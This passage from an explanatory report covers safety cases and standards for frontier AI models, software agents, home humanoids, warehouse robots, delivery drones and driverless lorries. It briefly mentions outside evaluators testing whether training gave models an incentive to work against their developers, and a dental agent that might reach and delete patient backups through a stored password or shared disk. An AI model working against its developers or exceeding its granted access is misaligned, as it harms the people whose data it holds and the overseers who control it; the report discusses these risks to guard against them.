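Numbers can also make people more confident than the evidence justifies. Suppose an author is 95% sure of each of the four goals under G2 and multiplies the four figures to get 81.45% for all of them together. The multiplication assumes that the goals fail independently. The answer would be 95% if they always failed together and 80% if no two ever did. The 95% was itself a guess, and the calculation leaves out any hazard that the team missed. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, two NASA researchers, reviewed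 methods for calculating confidence in such arguments in 2017 and showed that they could give implausible results.

Some numbers are worth keeping because they make assumptions visible. Nobody could have found the error in A1 if the safety case had said only that people "rarely" step in front of a robot. It makes sense to use figures for what somebody has counted or measured, and words for the remaining doubts.

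### Developers' own safety cases

Since 2024, researchers have proposed safety cases for the most capable general-purpose models, mainly to argue that a model won't cause a catastrophe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls these "alignment safety cases" and argues that they use the name of an engineering method but omit most of the method.

They mainly object that many alignment safety cases concentrate on the decision to release a finished model, and argue that it is safe because testers couldn't make it do anything terrible. Engineers start a safety case when they start designing and keep it up to date until the system goes out of service. An aircraft engine is safe, they point out, because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, and testing is only one part of the argument. They also find cases that present evidence for a claim without an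 argument connecting the two. For example, test results alone can't support the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", because someone has to explain why a model that fails those tests would also fail at every new attack.

The complaint about timing is fair to only some of this work. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) asks developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and counts design and training as development. Feakins and colleagues, who criticise the paper, grant that it mentions such steps but find the treatment brief. Developers also have a reason to rely on late tests. If they discover a model's abilities only after training, as Lee and colleagues say, early design decisions can't support as much of the argument as they do for an engine. That justifies more testing, but the safety case should still explain how the developer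 chose the training data and responded to warning signs along the way.

According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that building a safety case harms people's judgement and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper case is to gather evidence about risk throughout development. Both sides object to documents written at the end to justify a release, so their disagreement is smaller than it looks.

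In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI moves the argument to an earlier stage, saying that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a leading model. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration because new abilities keep emerging, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

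IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that, under the guidelines, several senior leaders review the documentation and each can veto the run. The managers in charge of the run answer for the documentation in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment. By 18 November, however, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced, and described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from internal use to release. This staged review is closer to the through-life approach that Feakins and colleagues want.

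The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, partly because they work by listing risks. The warehouse case has the same weakness at S1, which depends entirely on the hazard list. A careful reviewer can get reasonably close to a complete list for a robot in two halls, but there is much less reason to expect this for a model whose abilities nobody knows yet.

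The executives who hold the vetoes also work for a company that falls behind its competitors when it stops. OpenAI cited that disadvantage on 30 November when it proposed industry-wide limits that would require developers to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Outside scrutiny has also grown. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from within. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will test four claims, including that training gave models no incentive to work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding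 merely because it is unfavourable. In the blogger's view, the arrangement still falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

### Matching the case to the harm

Habli and colleagues expect the argument and evidence to become more detailed as a system becomes more critical, more novel or more uncertain. For the agent that renames photo files, a few sentences are enough:

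*The agent is safe enough to rename photos in one folder on this laptop. At worst it can give files the wrong names, because it can't open other folders and the originals are on a separate disk. I ran it on thirty varied folders and restored the originals afterwards. I will check again before giving it access to anything else.*

This safety case has a claim, a context, an argument and some evidence, and its author can also review it. It doesn't need a diagram, a confidence argument or an outside assessor. It still has to include the sentence about the separate disk, however much it is shortened.

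A middle-grade case, such as the warehouse robot's, needs the full tree and a reviewer from outside the development team. A safety engineer from another of the company's sites might be suitable, if they can spend a day in the halls and don't report to the manager who wants the robots running by Christmas.

The dental agent, with its original permissions, needs much more. The assessor should come from outside the company, have access to the complete test log, and write defeaters before reading the team's own. Every link that protects patients' records from permanent loss or disclosure needs an explicit confidence argument. To support the claim that the agent can't delete the backups, the team would have to explain why it believes that no stored password, shared disk or helpful engineer gives the agent another way to reach them.

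The assessor must also be able to reject the safety case. In some industries a regulator has that power by law, but no regulator has to approve the dental agent, so the company would have to give the assessor that power by contract. The contract could state that the agent gets no access to live data until the assessor accepts the case, that the assessor's fee is the same either way, and that the company must tell the dental practices if it replaces an assessor who rejected the case. A company that won't agree to such terms can still pay for an outside opinion, but it shouldn't call that opinion approval.

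## Robots in the home

A manufacturer writing a safety case for a home robot would rather follow a published standard than justify every limit itself. Several standards cover home robots, but the most relevant are old or unfinished, and none fully covers a robot that plans its own chores.

### Which standard covers which robot

The main standard is ISO 13482. Its first edition, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers servant robots like the one in the 80-year-old woman's flat, as well as robots that physically assist or carry people. Where appropriate, it also covers harm to pets and property. ISO acknowledged at the time that there were no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on how hard a robot can hit someone before it causes pain or injury, so manufacturers couldn't simply look up a limit.

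A new edition of ISO 13482 is close to completion. The draft issued for comment, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), also covers robots in businesses and adds clauses on cyber security, data protection and using lifts. It drops the clauses on robots that carry people. Its scope is mainly human safety and no longer mentions pets, so a team may have to analyse hazards to pets separately. ISO registered a final draft in July 2025, and its catalogue still listed that draft as awaiting approval in June 2026. A webinar page from the testing company Intertek, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, refers to "EN ISO 13482:2026", which suggests that the new edition has been published or soon will be. A manufacturer should check the catalogue before claiming to follow it.

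IEC 63682 is a draft standard for household appliances that gain robotic functions. The German edition, VDE's *Robots for household and similar use* (2026), covers indoor appliances and was open to objections until 15 July 2026. According to BSI's *Household and similar electrical appliances*, the original proposal excluded robot vacuums, which have their own standard, and robots that fall under ISO 13482. It left the dangers of a particular appliance, such as a hot plate, to that appliance's existing standard. A humanoid that uses an ordinary cooker seems to belong under ISO 13482, but its manufacturer should settle this with the assessor before the design is final.

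In the US and Canada, UL 3300 covers service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. UL Standards & Engagement's *How Standards are Making Robots Safe for Public and Commercial Spaces* explains that the standard sets speed limits and object-detection requirements for each class of robot. Robot arms must not trap anyone, and the robot must respond appropriately when a vulnerable person does something unexpected. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) notes that robots with parts that touch food may need to meet additional requirements. In March 2026, UL Solutions issued its first certificate for a robot in public places, to a machine that scans supermarket shelves (UL Solutions, 2026). That task is much easier than tidying a home with a small child in it.

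China approved its first six national standards for humanoid robots in October 2026, effective 1 April 2027. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists their subjects as general rules, perception, decision-making and planning, motion control, task operation, and simulation test platforms. The perception standard is voluntary and is mainly meant to make robots' abilities easier to compare. Sina's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026) reports that the simulation standard sets a common platform and repeatable test methods. An assessor could use these to test two robots in the same simulated kitchen. But a good planning score would be poor evidence of safety, because Zhang and colleagues found that capable planners could still produce dangerous plans.

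Buyers may also see IEC 62849 on a specification sheet. This standard, *Performance evaluation methods of robots for household and similar use* (IEC, 2025), provides performance tests for wheeled household robots but states that it doesn't deal with safety.

### Speed, force and what the gripper is holding

Under ISO's draft, designers deal with most hazards in the same order. They first try to remove the danger, for example by choosing a motor too weak to crush a hand, and then add safeguards, such as a sensor that stops the arm. Instructions and warnings cover any danger that remains. These are the weakest protection in a home, because a three-year-old can't read the manual and an adult may never open it.

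The draft includes requirements for the functions that control stopping, speed, force and balance, and for detecting objects and the surface the robot travels on. A compulsory annex sets out how dependable the safety functions must be. The required level depends on judgements similar to those used to assign level e to the woman's robot.

ISO defines a hazardous speed or force as one that creates an unacceptable risk, so the same movement may be acceptable near a healthy adult but hazardous near the woman. In a footnote, ISO tells manufacturers to consider whether some published figures, including those on how fast people approach a machine, are relevant to elderly people and children.

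Speed and force limits prevent different injuries. If a robot's arm swings into a woman's shoulder, the energy of the blow is proportional to the square of the arm's speed, so halving the speed removes three-quarters of the energy. If the arm slowly presses her hand against a cupboard, its speed hardly matters. The force has to be low enough not to injure her, and she has to be able to pull her hand free.

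Even a low force can be dangerous when the gripper holds something sharp. Suppose the arm can push with at most 50 newtons, roughly the weight of five kilograms. That force spread over a padded surface of 50 square centimetres gives a pressure of one newton per square centimetre. The same force through a knife point of one square millimetre gives 5,000 newtons per square centimetre. The planner decides when the robot picks up a knife, so testing the arm with an empty gripper covers only the easy case.

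### What the standards leave open for a planner

A home robot may choose its actions with a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. The clause on autonomous decisions and actions in ISO's draft takes up about one page of more than 120, which leaves little room for a detailed method of testing such a model.

Performance levels limit how often a safety function fails. They don't fill the gap, because every safety function may be working as intended when the robot throws away the woman's pill box.

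Intended use is also harder to define. A manufacturer normally states what its product is for, analyses that use along with foreseeable misuse, and warns against the rest. But people will ask a robot that accepts spoken instructions to do whatever they need at the time. The woman might ask it to change a light bulb, or to hold her arm while she gets out of the bath. The manufacturer needs to either analyse each job or make sure the robot reliably refuses it. A short list of permitted jobs is much easier to defend, and the manufacturer can add to it as evidence accumulates.

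Even with an ISO 13482 certificate, the team still needs its own analysis of the planner's choices, like the one for clearing the table.

### Why a balancing robot can't simply switch off

Cutting the power is the simplest way to stop most machines, and it works even if the software has crashed. The woman's robot would stay upright on its wheeled base, although its arm might drop a pan. A two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its joints to balance, so it falls over without power.

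A rough calculation shows how dangerous the fall could be. Suppose a rigid robot of height h topples about its feet, with its mass m spread evenly from top to bottom. Its centre of mass falls by h/2, which releases mgh/2 of energy. For a rod that rotates about one end, the energy of motion is mv²/6, where v is the speed of the top. Setting the two equal gives:

v = √(3gh)

When a robot 1.7 metres tall topples, its head hits the floor at about 7 metres per second, or 25 km/h. By comparison, ISO 13482 does not cover robots that travel faster than 20 km/h. If the robot is already leaning by five degrees when the power goes off, it lands about 1.2 seconds later. The woman is unlikely to get out of the way in time. A real robot's joints would probably fold as it fell, which would change these figures, but its full weight would still come down.

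A safer stop keeps the motors on until the robot has put down its load and sat or knelt, then cuts the power. This takes several seconds, and the battery, sensors, motors and balance software must all work throughout. That makes them part of the safety function, even though a fault in one of them may be the reason for stopping. A backup battery and joints that resist movement without power would help. The team should still assume that the robot will sometimes fall, and limit the harm by making it light and padded and keeping it away from anyone sitting or lying down.

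A home humanoid should lose power once it has fallen to the floor. Mint's *All alone with a robot* describes a humanoid that lost its remote connection during a demonstration in Beijing in 2026, collapsed onto its back and kept jerking. Staff had to pin it down to switch it off. A frail owner couldn't do that, so a home humanoid needs to detect when it has fallen and to have both a physical switch and a stop control that works from a distance.

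Aaron Prather of the standards organisation ASTM International ranks stability as the main safety concern for humanoids, and finds in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that no current standard fully covers the risks of dynamic balance. The draft of ISO 13482 has clauses on stability, including during a collision or while carrying a load. ISO is also writing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that could become unstable without power.

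ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers such robots whether they move on legs or wheels. BSI says it should fill a gap in industry, because the standard for driverless trucks excludes these robots and the standard for industrial robots doesn't deal with the risks of moving around. The new standard had reached the committee draft stage by June 2026, so experts were still commenting on an early version. According to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, more than 120 experts from 17 countries are involved and hope to publish it around May 2028.

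ISO 25785-1 will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. A manufacturer of home humanoids might be able to use its tests for falls, but not any protection that relies on trained staff keeping their distance, because a resident may be sitting beside the robot.

### Using a robot without training or an inspection

The warehouse robot's safety case depended on trained staff, dry floors and a locked gate. A home has no safety manager to maintain such conditions, and the manufacturer may never see it. The resident might have glass doors, a loose rug and a gas cooker that no engineer has checked.

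The people in the flat will also treat the robot in ways that a factory would forbid. The grandson may hang from its arm, and the cat may sleep against its warm base. The woman may grab it when she stumbles, which could pull it over on top of her. The manufacturer can foresee these events, so it should test for them with weighted dummies and not only warn against them in the manual.

An installer's visit would partly make up for the missing inspection. The installer could measure whether the robot's wheels grip the kitchen floor, mark the stairs, and ask where the woman keeps her medicine and how often a child visits. The robot could then refuse jobs that those conditions make unsafe. The visit would cost money, and its results would go out of date when she bought a new rug. But a home robot that can cook needs at least this much checking. If the manufacturer relies on a setup questionnaire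 instead, it should test whether ordinary owners answer it correctly.

### Remote operators and what sellers disclose

When a home robot can't do a chore, its manufacturer may let an employee control it remotely. When the American-Norwegian company 1X opened orders for its home humanoid, NEO, in October 2025, it said owners could schedule one of its staff to guide the robot through chores it hadn't learned. The operator sees the home through the robot's cameras.

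Remote control can make the robot more useful, but a remote operator, like the warehouse supervisor, would react too late to prevent a sudden collision or fall. The robot's own balance control, detection of people, and limits on speed and force should therefore stay active while a person controls it.

Cameras can also harm privacy, because an operator might see the woman getting dressed, her bank letters, or the grandson in the bath. Her carer and visitors may also appear on camera without agreeing to it. A reasonable minimum is that the woman approves each session, a light on the robot shows when someone is watching, and the robot can't enter the bedroom or bathroom during a session. The company should also record who connected and when. ISO's draft has clauses on data privacy and unauthorised use, and Gasgoo reports that a Chinese standard on remote operation of robots was open for public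 comment in October 2026.

The buyer of a home robot may not be the person it films. A son who buys one for his mother, for example, might want to check on her through its cameras. Oak Forest Robotics, a small company that plans to sell home robots, published a voluntary pledge in 2026 that a resident's private life belongs to the resident and not to the buyer. A company's own pledge is weak evidence of how it will behave, but the principle is sensible, and a buyer could ask for it in the contract.

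Remote help can also make a robot look more capable than it is. Suppose a seller reports that its robot completed 95 of 100 chores, but operators took over during 30 of those 95. The robot completed only 65 by itself. A buyer should ask for the number completed without help, and for a record of every time an operator prevented something dangerous.

Demonstration videos reveal even less. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, points out that they show what a robot can do in ideal conditions but not the rare, messy situations that determine whether it is safe. He cites Erikk Cass of iMerit, who thinks humanoid makers are about ten years behind driverless car makers in collecting and learning from such situations. iMerit supplies data services to AI developers, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

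There is also little experience with humanoid robots in use. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* reports 7,000 sales for industrial and professional use in 2025, many of them to research institutions or to companies collecting training data. The figure excludes consumer models. Reaching the 30 million failure-free hours needed to demonstrate level e in ordinary use would take about 20,000 homes using a robot four hours a day for a year. Sellers should therefore limit what the early robots may do.

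### Can a standard cover the relationship between person and robot?

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) that the revision of ISO 13482 leaves out the hardest part of safety, which is how the robot and the person affect each other. He says the robot changes what the person does, which changes what the robot perceives and does next, so safety depends on both of them together.

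Suppose the woman's robot approaches at a permitted speed and stops a metre away. It hasn't touched her or broken any limit, but she is startled, steps back and trips over the cat. The robot would pass a test that used a fixed dummy in her place.

Jae-Seong Lee accepts that ISO 13482 and related guidance recognise hazards such as unpredictable behaviour and incorrect decisions, but objects that they set no binding criteria or test methods for hazards that arise between person and robot. He also asks whose way of walking counts as normal, and argues that older adults, often the intended users, are not systematically represented in the working groups. Restricting the robot to tidy rooms and healthy adults wouldn't solve the problem, because it would then be of little use in most homes.

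The article's introduction overstates the case when it says that the update sets no limits and proposes no testing methods. ISO's draft has compulsory performance requirements for safety functions, verification clauses for many hazards and an example of how to evaluate braking distance. It also has clauses on mental stress and on whether people notice the robot. Jae-Seong Lee's narrower claim about the relationship between person and robot is more convincing.

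ISO's committee and the robot industry don't appear to have answered him publicly. They could reply that a compulsory limit needs reliable data, and that a badly chosen number might give false confidence. That reply has some merit, because a committee can't adopt a good test that researchers haven't yet developed. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, with less work on standards and on social and ethical questions.

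A manufacturer could already test some of the ways a robot's approach affects people's movements. It could ask people of the same ages as the intended users to do chores in a model flat while wearing safety harnesses, have the robot approach at different speeds and angles, and count how often they step back, stumble or reach for the robot. The results wouldn't give one safe speed for everyone, but they would be better evidence than a test that uses only a motionless dummy.

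### A robot vacuum and a humanoid that cooks

A robot vacuum and a humanoid may both use a camera to navigate the same flat, but the humanoid would need a far longer safety case. The comparison below assumes a four-kilogram vacuum that moves at 0.3 metres per second and the 70-kilogram humanoid from the falling example. Apart from the first row, the entries are judgements about what a manufacturer should show.

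| Requirement | Robot vacuum | Humanoid that lifts and cooks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | IEC 60335-2-2, or UL 1017 in the US | ISO 13482, with no published standard specifically for balancing robots in homes |
| Speed and force | Low weight and a soft bumper are nearly enough | Limits for each arm, including when it holds a knife or a hot pan |
| Stopping | Cut the power | Put down the load, sit or kneel, then cut the power |
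| Falling | Detect the top of the stairs | Keep its balance if someone pushes it, and limit the harm when it falls |
| Heat and food | Protect the battery and charger from fire | Prevent burns, fires, food contamination and allergic reactions |
| Children and pets | Keep fingers, hair and tails out of the brushes | Also test climbing, grabbing and sudden movements near the arms |
| Planning | Check that it stays within the area it may clean | Test complete chores, vague instructions and steps that are dangerous in combination |
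| Cameras | Leave them out, or keep the images on the device | Control remote access and record each session |
| Instructions | Ask the owner to pick up cables and small objects | Don't rely on the owner to read or remember them |
| Review | The manufacturer's own tests and a short safety case | A full safety case and an independent assessor |

The robot vacuum carries about 0.2 joules of energy when it bumps into someone's ankle. The falling humanoid releases nearly 600 joules, about 3,000 times as much. This is the main reason the vacuum's manufacturer can leave out a detailed analysis of its route planning. A bad route usually just leaves a corner dusty. The vacuum still needs protection against battery fires and must not become a trip hazard on the stairs.

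The humanoid's manufacturer can reduce the number of hazards it has to address by removing abilities. A version on a wheeled base doesn't topple when it loses power, provided its arms can't pull it over. If the robot couldn't operate the hob or hold a knife, it could still carry laundry and load the dishwasher, and the carer could load the sharp knives.

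## Warehouse robots, delivery drones and driverless trucks

Moving goods is a much narrower job than keeping house, and it stays roughly the same from the warehouse to the public road, but the possible harm grows. A warehouse robot that weighs half a tonne with its shelf has about 560 joules of kinetic energy at 1.5 metres per second. A fully loaded American lorry, at 36 tonnes and 65 miles per hour, has about 15 million. Operators also have less control over the surroundings outside the warehouse. They can train warehouse staff and lock the gates, but a drone flies over people who never agreed to it, and a lorry shares the road with the public.

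### Zones, speeds and people in the path

ISO 3691-4 is the main international standard for driverless vehicles that carry loads in workplaces. ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the current edition, covers autonomous mobile robots as well as older vehicles that follow a fixed route, but not remotely controlled ones. It defines these zones:

| Zone | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operating zone | The defined area in which the vehicle works | Both indoor halls |
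| Operating hazard zone | A part of it where a person could be exposed to a hazard | The place where the robot picks up a shelf |
| Restricted zone | An enclosed space that keeps out unauthorised people | A hall for trained staff only |
| Confined zone | An enclosed space that keeps out everyone | A storage block with no walkways |
| Public zone | A space open to people without training or instruction | A shopping centre |

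The standard doesn't cover the additional hazards of public zones or roads. If lorry drivers can walk in from the loading bay, the hall starts to resemble a public zone, and the manufacturer's certificate provides little evidence of the drivers' safety.

The permitted speed depends on the space around the vehicle and on whether its system for detecting people is active. TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021) reproduces an example from the previous edition. A vehicle with more than half a metre clear on both sides and ahead may travel at its rated speed while the detection system is active. If detection is muted, the limit is 0.3 metres per second, and floor markings or extra warnings from the vehicle are required. The warehouse robot would need 12 centimetres to stop at that speed, according to the stopping formula used earlier.

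A robot sliding under a shelf has to mute its scanner, because it would otherwise treat the shelf's legs as an obstacle and never reach the shelf. Muting the scanner in the wrong place would be dangerous. According to Pepperl+Fuchs, a sensor manufacturer, the standards therefore require the vehicle to establish its position to performance level d before it switches detection off. An ordinary navigation map may be accurate enough for finding a shelf but not dependable enough for deciding when to mute the scanner.

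The functions that detect people and control the brakes also need level d, but the detection requirement is narrower than a buyer might expect. *A Digital Twin Approach for Adaptive Compliance in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) quotes the 2020 clause, which requires the vehicle to stop before its rigid parts touch a stationary person but expressly excludes anyone who steps into its path or walks towards it.

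Suppose a warehouse robot's scanner triggers the brakes at 1.35 metres, which is enough to avoid hitting a packer who is standing still. If the packer is walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, it will still be moving at about 1.3 metres per second when they collide. Buyers should therefore ask for tests with moving dummies, whichever edition of the standard the robot is certified to.

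The standard lets the robot change the size of its detection field with its speed, direction and load. A field long enough for full speed would make the robot stop for every rack in a narrow aisle, while a shorter one would not give it enough room to stop at the speeds it reaches in the main corridor. The standard leaves the details to the designer, and *A Digital Twin Approach for Adaptive Compliance in Cyber-Physical Systems* calls the clauses on field size ambiguous and general. One design combines an emergency stop with an outer field where the robot only slows down, so it can keep working near people.

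ANSI's *ISO 3691-4:2023* summarises several other requirements. The brakes must come on if the power fails or the vehicle loses control of its speed or steering, and the vehicle must stop if it exceeds its rated speed. The load must stay in place even during an emergency stop. These rules don't cover the quality of the route planner, and they don't need to for collisions with a stationary person.

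### Maker, integrator and user

In the US, a separate series of standards, ANSI/A3 R15.08, divides duties among the companies involved. ANSI explains that Part 1, from 2020 and reaffirmed without technical changes in 2026, applies to the manufacturer. Part 2, from 2023, applies to the integrator, which adapts the robots to a particular job and site. Part 3, new in 2026, applies to the user. The series is mainly for workplaces where people are trained in how to behave around the robots.

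The split reflects a change in where people can get hurt. A worker has to approach a fixed robot arm to be injured, but a mobile robot can approach someone who isn't working with it. Pratt (2022), who chaired the committee that wrote the series, says in *Introduction to Industrial Mobile Robot Safety* that the entire facility becomes the robot's "cell".

Under Part 1, the manufacturer states the environment in which the robot can operate safely. The robot must avoid collisions, control its speed and stop within a known distance, and a new route must not introduce hazards. The route requirement is hard to test directly because nobody can list every route the robot might choose. A manufacturer can make it manageable by setting limits for particular places, such as a low speed at every blind corner, so they apply whichever route the planner picks.

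The draft of Part 2 that Pratt presented requires the integrator to assess the actual site, preferably with the user's help, rather than simply repeat the manufacturer's risk assessment. The integrator also records anything that could confuse the sensors, such as mirrors or glass doors. The robots then have to pass tests on that site. The draft calls for dummies that stand, sit, kneel and lie down, which are more useful than a single upright post because a packer picking up a dropped label has a very different shape from one who is walking.

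The Robot Report notes that the user is responsible for training and safe working practices, based on what the manufacturer and integrator provide. A user who modifies the robot or the system also takes on the duties of a manufacturer or integrator. If a warehouse company fits taller shelves, for example, it has to show that the robots can still brake in a turn without tipping the shelves over.

Some mobile robots carry an arm that picks goods from shelves. ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, covers the arm. Its 2025 edition is the first major revision since 2011. The new edition states functional safety requirements that the old one left largely implicit, sorts robots into two classes, and adds cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect safety. It also incorporates earlier guidance on people working beside robots. It refers to "collaborative applications" instead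 of "collaborative robots" because an arm that is harmless with an empty gripper may be dangerous when it holds a box cutter.

### How safe robots make an unsafe fleet

Fifty warehouse robots can create a hazard together even if each one follows every rule. The fleet planner, the program that assigns jobs and routes, determines where they all are at any moment, and no robot's sensors cover the whole hall.

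Blocking a fire exit is the simplest case. Suppose the exit is 2.4 metres wide and each robot is 0.9 metres wide. One robot waiting in front of it leaves people room to get out, but two leave a gap of only 0.6 metres. Each robot can correctly report that it wouldn't block the exit on its own. Similarly, two robots might pass on either side of a packer, each with the correct clearance, and leave the packer no room to step back.

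A fleet planner can also invalidate a safety case without changing any robot. The case for the warehouse robot assumed that people step in front of a given robot no more than once in a thousand hours. If a new planner saves time by sending the robots past the packing station four times as often, encounters could become four times as common. The scanner would still fail in one encounter in a thousand, but dangerous failures would occur once in 250,000 hours instead of once in a million.

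Recovery from a fault is another weak point. After a network failure, twenty robots may start moving at the same moment while staff are standing among them looking for the cause.

The team therefore needs rules for the fleet as well as for each robot. These rules can forbid robots from waiting near exits, limit the number in an aisle, and require them to restart one at a time after a person has checked the floor. A monitor separate from the planner should receive every robot's position and enforce the rules. Each robot should still detect and stop for people on its own, because this has to work even when the network fails.

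Mixed fleets make this harder, since robots from two manufacturers may have separate planners that both treat the same crossing as free. ISO 21423:2026 covers communication and interoperability between industrial mobile robots, which should make it easier for one monitor to follow them all. Someone still has to decide which planner's robots give way, and neither planner will receive messages from forklift drivers. Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV) offer guidance for an extended risk assessment by both the operator and the manufacturer when driverless vehicles meet crossing or mixed traffic.

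The EU's Machinery Regulation also requires autonomous mobile machinery, where relevant, to have a **supervisory function** that lets a person receive information and alerts remotely. The only commands the supervisor may give through it are to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The supervisor must be able to see the working area, directly or through cameras, and the machine's protective devices must be working. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

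This is a sensible minimum for a warehouse, but it means that if the supervision system crashes, every robot has to stop, including those in doorways and in front of exits. The manufacturer therefore needs to decide where robots may stop before it designs the stop function. The regulation also doesn't require anyone to watch continuously, so the supervisor can clear a blocked aisle but can't replace the scanner.

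### Robots on the pavement

A delivery robot on a pavement does much the same work as a warehouse robot, but among children, dogs and people looking at their phones. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) finds few if any applicable standards for robots in public spaces, so its safety panel borrowed ISO 13482 and a specification for people working beside industrial robots.

The panel's tests also show why a buyer should ask which parts of a robot are there for safety. In one case, only the robot's bumper was part of a safety function. The panel also tested how well the robot would avoid collisions if it relied on its depth camera, but that safety function was hypothetical. A bumper has to touch a toddler to detect one, which may be acceptable for a light, slow robot with soft edges but not for a heavier one.

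In the US, approval of delivery robots depends largely on state and local law, and the limits vary widely. Virginia's first law on delivery robots, in 2017, allowed them to weigh up to 50 pounds and travel at up to 10 miles per hour. Pennsylvania's 2020 law allowed up to 550 pounds, without cargo, and up to 12 miles per hour on pavements. At top speed, a robot at Pennsylvania's weight limit has about 16 times as much kinetic energy as one at Virginia's. Complying with a weight limit is therefore weak evidence of safety, and operators should still test their robots with dummies of different heights and show what the robots do at a kerb.

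### Drones beyond the pilot's sight

A delivery drone is useful only if it can fly further than its pilot can see. Britain and many other countries assess such flights with versions of the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which requires stronger evidence of safety when the risk on the ground or in the air is higher. In the US, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still requires most commercial drones to have a waiver for the particular operation before they fly beyond visual line of sight, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. The largest delivery companies have also obtained air carrier certificates, like those held by small airlines.

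The FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, in August 2025. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) describes it as a replacement for a patchwork of waivers and exemptions. The main proposals are:

- Drones would fly no higher than 400 feet and take off from access-controlled sites with boundaries the FAA has approved, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*.
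- Responsibility would rest with organisations instead of individual pilots. The weight limit would rise from 55 to 1,320 pounds, as AirData, a drone software company, notes.
- A package delivery company could fly up to 100 drones of at most 55 pounds under a permit. Larger operations would need a certificate and a formal safety management system.
- Manufacturers would declare that their aircraft meet standards the FAA has accepted, without going through the full certification that airliners need.

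This would require less proof for each flight and rely more on the company's organisation. The change makes sense for a business that flies the same route hundreds of times a day, because a hundred separate waivers wouldn't show whether the company learns from its near misses.

The FAA's Part 108 rule was not yet final in early December 2026. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the White House's regulatory office had been reviewing it since 10 July, and that the law gave the FAA until 7 December to issue it. A presidential order had set an earlier date of 1 February, but a long government shutdown and a second round of comments, open until 11 February, delayed the rule. A senior transport official quoted in FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* said the final rule would closely resemble the public proposal. Until the rule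 takes effect, a company planning a delivery service has to design it to fit the waiver it can get.

The main dispute is about which aircraft must give way. Under the proposal, some crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position electronically would have to yield to drones, except near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. More than half of the original comments addressed the right-of-way provisions, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*, and the FAA reopened comments on them in January 2026.

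A pilot's duty to yield to a drone helps only if the pilot sees it. FAA guidance allows about 12.5 seconds for a pilot to notice another aircraft, recognise the danger and move out of the way. If a light aircraft flying at 50 metres per second meets a drone head-on at 30, the pilot would have to spot an object perhaps 2.5 metres across from a kilometre away. The proposed rule therefore does more to settle who is at fault than to prevent the collision. Supporters can argue that a small drone can't avoid an aircraft it has no means of detecting, and that a broadcasting device is a modest thing to ask of a pilot. Drones that can detect aircraft that aren't broadcasting would still be a better protection, at least where low-flying helicopters and crop sprayers are common.

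### A safety case for a driverless lorry

A lorry travelling at 65 miles per hour needs about 114 metres to stop if it reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at four metres per second squared. Stopping can be unsafe, because another lorry may be close behind. The fallback is usually to pull onto the hard shoulder or take an exit, and the lorry must be able to do this even with a burst tyre or a failed sensor. US rules require the driver to put out warning devices within ten minutes of stopping. A driverless lorry has no one to do this, so operators have asked to use flashing lights on the cab instead.

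Aurora Innovation, a US company that develops driverless lorries, has published the framework of its safety case since 2021. The top claim is that its self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it:

| Claim | What it covers | Example of a question for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Proficient | Normal driving | Does the lorry leave room for a car joining from a slip road? |
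| Fail-safe | Faults and failures | Can it reach the shoulder after losing its main computer? |
| Continuously improving | Finding and fixing safety problems | How long did the last serious problem stay open? |
| Resilient | Foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events | What happens if someone brakes in front of it to make it stop? |
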